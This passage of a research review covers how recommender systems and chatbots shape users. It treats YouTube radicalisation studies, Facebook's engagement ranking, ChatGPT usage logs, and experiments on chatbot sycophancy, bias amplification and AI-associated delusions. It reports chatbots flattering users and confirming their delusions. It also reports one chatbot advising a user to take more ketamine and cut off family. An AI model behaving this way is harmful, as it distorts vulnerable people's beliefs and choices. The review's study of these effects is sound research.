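The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues traced which channels Alt-right commenters had come from, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured how large the far-right audience was and how people reached each video. An audience can stay the same size while some people join and others leave, so the far-right audience could be stable even if 40% of Alt-right commenters had come from milder channels. The two groups disagree about whether milder channels lead people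 to extreme ones, but neither could settle the recommender's role because neither recorded the personalised recommendations that viewers saw.

### Separating the recommender from the viewer

Three years later, an overlapping team devised a way to see both. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, built automated accounts that copied real people and then stopped copying them:

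1. Four accounts watch the same 60 videos, in order, from one person's browsing history, so YouTube has the same information about each account.
2. One account goes on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three let YouTube choose. One plays the top video in the sidebar, one picks at random from the sidebar's first 30, and one picks at random from the homepage's first 15.
4. The researchers compare how partisan the videos were. The difference between the first account and each of the others is their estimate of the person's own preference.

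They repeated this for 125 people, of whom 32 watched mostly centrist news and 93 watched varying amounts of far-right material. The viewing histories ran from October 2021 to December 2022. The baseline gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos is 0.08. In all three cases, the real person's choices were more partisan than the videos YouTube recommended. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the number of far-right videos in the first 60.

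A second experiment measured how long YouTube keeps recommending videos that match a taste the viewer has dropped. Accounts followed the viewing histories of 44 far-right viewers and then switched to a centrist's. Within about 30 videos of the switch, their sidebars looked like a centrist's. The homepage adapted more slowly, and a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90 videos. It took longer to adapt when an account had watched 120 far-right videos before the switch than when it had watched 30.

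The bot results are good evidence that a viewer who passively accepted YouTube's suggestions in early 2023 would, on average, have seen less partisan videos than these people chose. This counts against the popular claim that the recommender leads passive viewers to extremes. But the bots also followed recommendations, so the comparison doesn't show what people would have watched without a recommender. Suppose a sidebar lists 30 videos, three of them far-right, and a viewer always clicks one of those three. A bot that picks at random would click one of them 10% of the time. The method attributes the whole difference to the viewer, although the recommender supplied every video the viewer clicked.

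Past recommendations may also have shaped the person's taste before the experiment began, and the method would count that influence as preference too. Experiments with the bots therefore cannot detect a preference shift.

YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 and said that this cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. The earlier system may have behaved differently from the one the researchers tested, and nobody outside the company can test it now. The researchers also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days and had no data from mobile phones.

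Researchers have to measure attitudes as well as viewing to detect a preference shift. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) combines two surveys taken a year apart with the participants' YouTube histories from that year. It compares 52 people whose views became more extreme with 286 whose views did not change. The first group watched more videos about gaming, science and technology, and vehicles, while the second watched more comedy, music and films. These differences might reflect age or sex, for instance if young men were more likely both to watch gaming videos and to change their views. The histories also do not show what YouTube recommended. The randomised experiments on an imitation of YouTube avoid both problems, but their participants watched for only minutes.

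### Publishers and parties that adapt to the ranking

A ranking can also affect users by changing what producers choose to make, as in the earlier example of angry posts. The best-documented case is a change that Facebook, now Meta, made to its News Feed in January 2018. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reconstructed it from internal company documents in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim was to encourage "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family, because research had linked passive viewing to lower well-being. The documents show that the company was also worried about a decline in comments, likes and reshares.

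Facebook measured success with a points system. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a substantial comment or a reshare with text was worth 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people were connected. Ignoring the multipliers, a family photo with 200 likes and 3 substantial comments would earn 290 points, while a provocative article with 50 likes, 40 angry reactions and 60 substantial comments would earn 2,050.

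In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was spreading furthest. He cited a BuzzFeed list mocking white people, which had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters attacked BuzzFeed for publishing the list, but their comments still raised its score in Facebook's points system. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

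Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the ranking change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

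These reports come from people with something to gain. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had reason to want the ranking changed, and a party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own negative campaign. The Polish figures are one team's estimate of its own behaviour. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but this followed clashes over Catalan independence, which could have caused the rise on their own. But similar complaints came from Taiwan and India, and Facebook's own data scientists found them credible enough to warn managers. A stronger test would compare what the same publishers and parties posted on Facebook and on another network before and after January 2018. If only their Facebook posts became angrier, general political tension could not be the main cause.

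Facebook's internal researchers had claimed that a ranking change rewarded outrage and that producers had noticed. Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is probably true, but the researchers' claim was narrower. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to answering it when he said that people will exploit any system of this kind and that Facebook had a team to find and limit such abuse.

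That team found a partial remedy. Facebook's formula raised a post's rank if people were likely to comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. Tests showed that weakening this boost for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend the change to other subjects if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the measure whose side effects the team was trying to correct. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

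### Who uses ChatGPT, and for what

Outsiders can audit a chatbot by sending it prompts, but they rarely see what other people ask it. The largest usage records therefore come from the companies that run chatbots. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analysed OpenAI's logs. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the research, the sample was 1.58 million messages that adults with consumer accounts sent between May 2024 and July 2025. Language models sorted the messages by topic and purpose.

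The mix of people using ChatGPT changed substantially. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that typically feminine names rose from 37% to 52% of classifiable user names between January 2024 and July 2025. By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Users were still young, with people aged 18 to 25 sending 46% of the messages, according to Gizmodo.

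The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%, although work messages also increased in number. Most of this change came from existing users asking for different things, not from new users with different needs. By mid-2025, users asked for information or advice in about half of all messages, asked for something to be produced, such as a draft or a plan, in 40%, and expressed thoughts or feelings without a request in 11%. OpenAI reported that in the first quarter of 2026 ChatGPT's audience continued to broaden, while the balance between work and other uses followed past trends.

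In the retention model discussed earlier, a minority shrinks because its members leave a service that suits them badly. Women's share of ChatGPT's users rose instead. This does not refute the model, because the figures are shares of current users and do not show how many people left. During rapid growth, newcomers could easily outnumber the disappointed users who were leaving.

The records also don't show how much of the shift ChatGPT caused. Better answers may have led people to try it for more things, and OpenAI cites improved models as one reason existing users became more active. But publicity, friends' recommendations and growing familiarity could have had the same effect without any change in the model.

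Whatever caused it, the shift changes what a company would learn from its users. If people rate work and personal conversations at the same rate, the number of personal ratings per work rating would rise from about 1.1 to 2.3. A reward model trained on these ratings would give personal conversations about twice as much influence relative to work as before, without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

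### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Records of what people ask a chatbot do not show whether its answers serve them well. Researchers from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto examined this in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for disempowerment potential, meaning a risk that a conversation would leave someone with false beliefs, value judgements that were not really their own, or actions that did not fit their values. Claude models classified the conversations, and the researchers read only summaries of groups of similar conversations.

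| Type of potential | A severe case | Usual course of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | Escalates |
| Value judgement distortion | A user trusts only Claude to say what is right | Stays at the same level |
| Action distortion | A user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Stays at the same level |

Among severe cases, reality distortion was the most common type, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any type occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those on software, which accounted for about 40% of use. Some conversations also contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048%, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their values, for example by sending a message that Claude had written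 and then regretting it.

In the escalating conversations, a user voices a suspicion and asks for Claude's opinion, Claude confirms it emphatically, and the user returns with a larger version of the same suspicion. This is close to a feedback loop in progress. It resembles the mutual reinforcement in the lock-in hypothesis, but it happens within one conversation and needs no retraining. The records cannot show how far the same users would have gone if Claude had disagreed.

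The rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. They report that over 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale from none to severe. That is a lenient standard, since a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The researchers also could not follow a person from one conversation to the next, so they would have missed anyone who came to regret Claude's advice but didn't say so in the same chat.

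### Why the rate rose

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to study change over a longer period, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

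The rate rose most sharply at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, so the new models may have been more inclined to validate or direct their users. But the increase built up over several months, and a change in the model alone should have appeared at once. People also brought Claude more questions on high-risk subjects such as relationships. This doesn't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

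Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started to rate their conversations. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential could also have risen even if their number stayed the same. Suppose users rate 100 conversations, 60 of them to complain about basic errors, and 4 of the other 40 have disempowerment potential. If a better model halves the errors, users rate only 70 conversations, and the same 4 make up 5.7% instead of 4%.

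Anthropic could partly separate the model's contribution from the users' by giving old and new opening messages to old and new models. With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

| Share of answers with disempowerment potential | Late-2024 model | Late-2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Opening messages from late 2024 | 2% | 3% |
| Opening messages from late 2025 | 4% | 6% |

Here the new model alone adds 1 percentage point and the new messages alone add 2. Together they add 4, because the new model responds worse to the kind of message that has become more common. The test works only for opening messages, since everything a user writes later depends partly on the answers so far. It also would not explain why the messages changed. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a new model may change who uses Claude, who rates it and how openly people talk to it. If so, some of the 2 points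 would be an effect of earlier models. Giving a random group of users the old model for a few months after a release would measure those effects too.

### How users rated these conversations

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation, and this held for all three types of disempowerment potential and across subjects. The thumbs-up rate was above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values or accepted a judgement that was not their own.

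That last contrast is partly due to how the researchers identified harm. They often identified regretted actions from users' expressions of regret, and someone who says "it wasn't me" about a message is unlikely to click the thumbs-up. A person who has adopted a false belief usually doesn't know it is false, so they have no reason to complain. Low ratings can therefore reflect harms that users have noticed, but other harmful conversations are rated positively.

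The comparison shows that a company that trained directly on these ratings would reward many of the conversations it should worry about, as Williams and colleagues found with simulated users. It does not prove that people prefer disempowering answers. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply, and people who seek personal advice may simply give thumbs-ups more readily.

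Sharma and colleagues tested whether an Anthropic reward model, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, would select disempowering answers more often than chance. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to write 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw such answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered each one 32 times, and the reward model picked the best answer. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. Training on that reward would probably not make the problem much worse, but it would not correct it.

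## Experiments on how people change when they use these systems

Researchers can test how these systems affect users, one half of the feedback loop, by randomly assigning people different answers or models and comparing what they then believe, want or do.

### Affirmation in personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what users have done or plan to do. They used three sets of prompts:

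- 3,027 general requests for personal advice. The models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than people did.
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum had judged all of these authors to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47%.

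Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% is probably a difference in percentage points, since it is the average of the three figures, and a percentage increase over the Reddit forum's rate of zero would be undefined. If so, the models affirmed about 87% of the actions in the advice requests, compared with 39% for people.

The rates for advice and harmful actions exclude answers that took no clear position. Only 1,432 of the median model's 6,560 answers about harmful actions took a clear position, so explicit endorsements made up roughly a tenth of the 6,560.

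Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with an affirming or a disapproving model. The affirming model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. The table shows how much higher or lower participants' ratings were with affirming replies, on a scale from 1 to 7.

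| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming replies.

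A warm tone did not change a reply's effect on participants' judgements, and neither did telling them that the reply came from an AI, although they trusted it less than when they thought a person had written it. Affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain why they made people less willing to apologise.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often interpreted neutral replies as approval. The results therefore do not show how much of the difference came from affirmation raising people's confidence and how much from criticism lowering it. In the live chats, nobody could check the participant's version of events. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case greater confidence was not a mistake. The researchers measured attitudes immediately after a single interaction, so they did not find out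 whether the effect lasted or whether anyone later made amends.

### How these preferences could affect training

Participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

In the live-chat experiment, the affirming group rated quality 0.46 points higher than the other group did. Judging from the published margin of error, a random participant from the affirming group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 59% of the time. That is a weak preference, but a reward model trained on a million such ratings could easily learn it and steer the chatbot towards affirming answers. If people also returned to the affirming model more often, as they said they would, more of the next round's ratings would come from its users.

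Cheng and colleagues argue that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already made chatbots more affirming, but they did not test this part of the loop, because they did not retrain a model on their participants' ratings. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update and the experiments by Williams and colleagues with simulated users make their argument plausible. But the strength of the effect depends on what else a company rewards. The Anthropic reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested neither favoured nor disfavoured disempowering answers.

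In a direct test, researchers would train one copy of a model on participants' immediate ratings and another on ratings the same people gave a month later. They would then randomly assign new participants to the two copies. If the first copy affirmed people more and left them more certain they were right, the experiment would have traced a full feedback cycle, from people's ratings to the model's behavior and back to people's beliefs.

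Preferences also vary between people. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* analysed Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. Many users found flattery irritating, and some wrote instructions to suppress it. Others, especially people dealing with trauma or isolation, sought and valued affirmation. Someone who has suppressed the flattery may then rate the answers highly, so ratings alone would not show that they dislike the chatbot's usual behaviour.

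### A model that exaggerated a small bias

A model can also influence people without flattering them. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, followed a small error from people to a model and back to people:

1. Fifty participants each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.
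2. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements. It classified 65% of new groups as more sad.
3. Fifty new participants judged 300 groups. After each judgement, they saw the network's answer and could change their own.

The network exaggerated the bias because the human judgements were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it classified every group as more sad. If the faces don't help predict the label, the best strategy is to always choose the more common label, as in Taori and Hashimoto's example of the model that always answers "nurse".

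Before seeing any of the network's answers, the new participants chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. The average rose to 56.3% while they worked with the network, and to 61.4% in the last 50 trials. These figures are for participants' first judgement of each group, made before they saw the network's answer to it, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying individual answers.

Glickman and Sharot repeated the sequence with human participants in place of the network to test whether people would have had the same influence. These participants studied the original judgements and then judged new groups, choosing "more sad" 55% of the time, which was not significantly different from the original 53%. In two further versions, the researchers misled participants about whose answers they were seeing. The table shows how far the share of "more sad" judgements rose above each participant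 group's starting level.

| Source of the answers | Participants thought it was an AI | Participants thought it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Network | +6.4 points | +3.9 points |
| People | +2.5 points | +0.9 points (not significant) |

Both the answers and the label affected how quickly the bias grew. Participants changed their judgement in 33% of the cases where the network's answer differed from theirs, but in only 11% of the cases where a person's did.

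Glickman and Sharot's experiment covered one pass through the loop. They did not train a second network on the newly biased judgements, so they did not show that the bias grows with each cycle. A second network might exaggerate the bias again, but participants who practised alone lost their initial bias, so time away from the network might weaken the effect. The researchers do not know how long the effect lasts.

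A second task tested whether accurate algorithms have the opposite effect. Participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving right. One algorithm overestimated this by 25 points on average, and people who used only that algorithm came to overestimate it by about 5 points. An accurate algorithm reduced people's errors. In the main experiment, where people used both, the two algorithms had equally large effects, but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

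Glickman and Sharot also used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants looked at photographs of six people of different races and genders and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. They did this before and after seeing some of the generated pictures. The share who picked the white man rose from 32% to 38%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28% to 27%.

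### Loneliness and dependence over longer periods

Loneliness and dependence may take weeks to develop, so single sessions can reveal little about them. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) measured participants' loneliness before and after daily conversations with a companion chatbot for a week. Loneliness fell after each session, and on most days the level after the session was lower than in the control group. But loneliness also declined in the control group over the week, so the chatbot did not cause all of the improvement. The analysis includes only people who completed all seven days. If people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to drop out, the results overstate its benefits.

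OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a longer trial, described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). It compared text with neutral and engaging voices, and personal conversations with non-personal and open-ended ones. It measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The trial can test whether an engaging voice makes people more dependent than text does, but not whether having a chatbot makes people lonelier than having none, because every group used one.

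Comparing heavy users with light users would not show whether chatbot use makes people lonelier, because loneliness may lead people to talk to a chatbot more. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* notes that loneliness is both a cause and an effect of problematic internet use.

Chatbots can also help people with mental health problems. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites a trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list. This comparison does not separate the chatbot's effect from the benefit of receiving any attention.

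### Delusions reinforced in conversation

*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) defines AI-associated psychosis as the onset or worsening of psychotic symptoms in association with intensive or prolonged chatbot use. Most reported cases involve delusions (beliefs that persist despite conflicting evidence) rather than hallucinations or disordered thought, so some researchers prefer the term "AI delusions".

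*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. He talked with a chatbot and within weeks came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. On its advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases.

Few of these cases have clinical confirmation. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) cites a review that found 17 possible cases in the media, but cautions that they are not clinically validated. Other causes may have contributed. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) summarises a published clinical report on a 26-year-old woman whose delusions centred on using a chatbot to bring back a dead sibling. Before the delusions began, she had gone 36 hours without sleep and had resumed taking stimulants.

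Case reports can show how a delusion developed, but not how often chatbots cause one. If 25 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, 800 million users would include 200,000 such cases a year. Many of these people would probably discuss their beliefs with a chatbot. Some of the reported cases could therefore have occurred anyway, and many cases that chatbots did cause may have gone unreported.

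In 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. This includes people who were already ill, and it does not show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. The estimate is not comparable with the 0.076% that Sharma and colleagues found for Claude, because they counted conversations with a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, not users with possible symptoms.

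Formal models help explain how a conversation could strengthen a delusion. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* simulates a user who updates their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. This user can still become confident in a false belief if the chatbot is sycophantic, and restricting the chatbot to true statements does not eliminate the problem.

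An invented example shows how true statements can mislead. A chatbot user thinks there is a 10% chance that a colleague is spying on them. Of 20 relevant facts, 6 double the odds that this is true and 14 halve them. If the chatbot mentions all 20, the user's estimate should fall below 0.1%. If it mentions only the 6 that support the suspicion, and the user takes them for a fair sample, the estimate should rise to 88%.

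A chatbot's earlier answers may matter even more than its agreement with the user. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) models how delusional content passes between a user and a chatbot. The strongest influence it found was the effect of the chatbot's earlier statements on its later ones, which then reinforced the user's beliefs. If this is right, making a chatbot less agreeable would solve only part of the problem. Starting a new conversation might help, unless a memory feature carries the earlier statements over.

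### Whether chatbots moderate opinion

Some writers expect chatbots to make people's opinions less extreme. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes the philosopher Dan Williams, who argues that social media shifted power from experts to the public. Williams calls language models "a technocratising force" because he thinks they return influence to experts.

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (March 2026), John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times tested how chatbots affect political views. The online magazine Hvylya reports that he used simulated users, half of them with political personas based on real Americans' beliefs, who discussed 61 topics from an American election survey. He found that all the chatbots he examined nudged users away from extreme positions and towards views closer to those of experts. Grok pulled most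 users towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left.

James Rosen-Birch objects in UnHerd (2026) that Burn-Murdoch's analysis did not measure how real people respond. He says Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion as 80% of their initial position plus 20% of the chatbot's. Rosen-Birch argues that the persuasion research Burn-Murdoch cites does not justify these weights, because it tested models that researchers had instructed to persuade people.

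This formula makes moderation almost inevitable. On a scale from −10 to 10, suppose someone starts at 9 and the chatbot's answer is at 1. Their final position is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4. If a sycophantic chatbot moves its answer to 7, they end up at 8.6. People become more extreme only if the chatbot is more extreme than they are. Burn-Murdoch did test chatbots that knew the user's politics, so Rosen-Birch is wrong that he ignored sycophancy. But the formula cannot represent someone who becomes more certain after hearing agreement, as participants did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

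Experiments with real people provide better evidence that chatbots can correct false beliefs. Cheng and colleagues cite research by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) investigates how such conversations work. One of its experiments, with 903 people, found no clear evidence that the effect of a full conversation depended on the type of conspiracy theory.

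*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) extends this work to theories about recent events, including a political assassination. Its experiment randomly assigned 1,982 people to discuss their beliefs with Gemini 2.5 Pro, discuss something unrelated with it, or read fixed information. The comparison with fixed information matters because people might change their minds after reading the same facts without a chatbot.

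Chatbots can also reduce partisan hostility under some conditions. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) studied conversations in which people met unexpected disagreement from their own side or unexpected agreement from the other side. It doesn't show how ordinary chatbots affect people who choose their own topics.

These results are compatible with the evidence on sycophancy. A chatbot can use published evidence to rebut a widely discussed conspiracy theory, but in a private quarrel it has only the user's version of events. Researchers also directed participants in the conspiracy experiments to discuss their beliefs with a chatbot, whereas a person with a delusion may steer an ordinary chatbot towards agreement or abandon one that disagrees.

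The earlier experiments on political feeds showed that social media's effects also vary more than the contrast suggests. Moving people towards expert opinion helps them when the experts are right, but if the experts are wrong, it could spread the same mistake to millions of people and make it harder to draw attention to dissenting evidence.

The effect on public opinion also depends on how many people discuss politics with chatbots. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 election. Only 9% had used a chatbot for political information in the previous four weeks, compared with 36% who had used social media and 54% who had relied on television.
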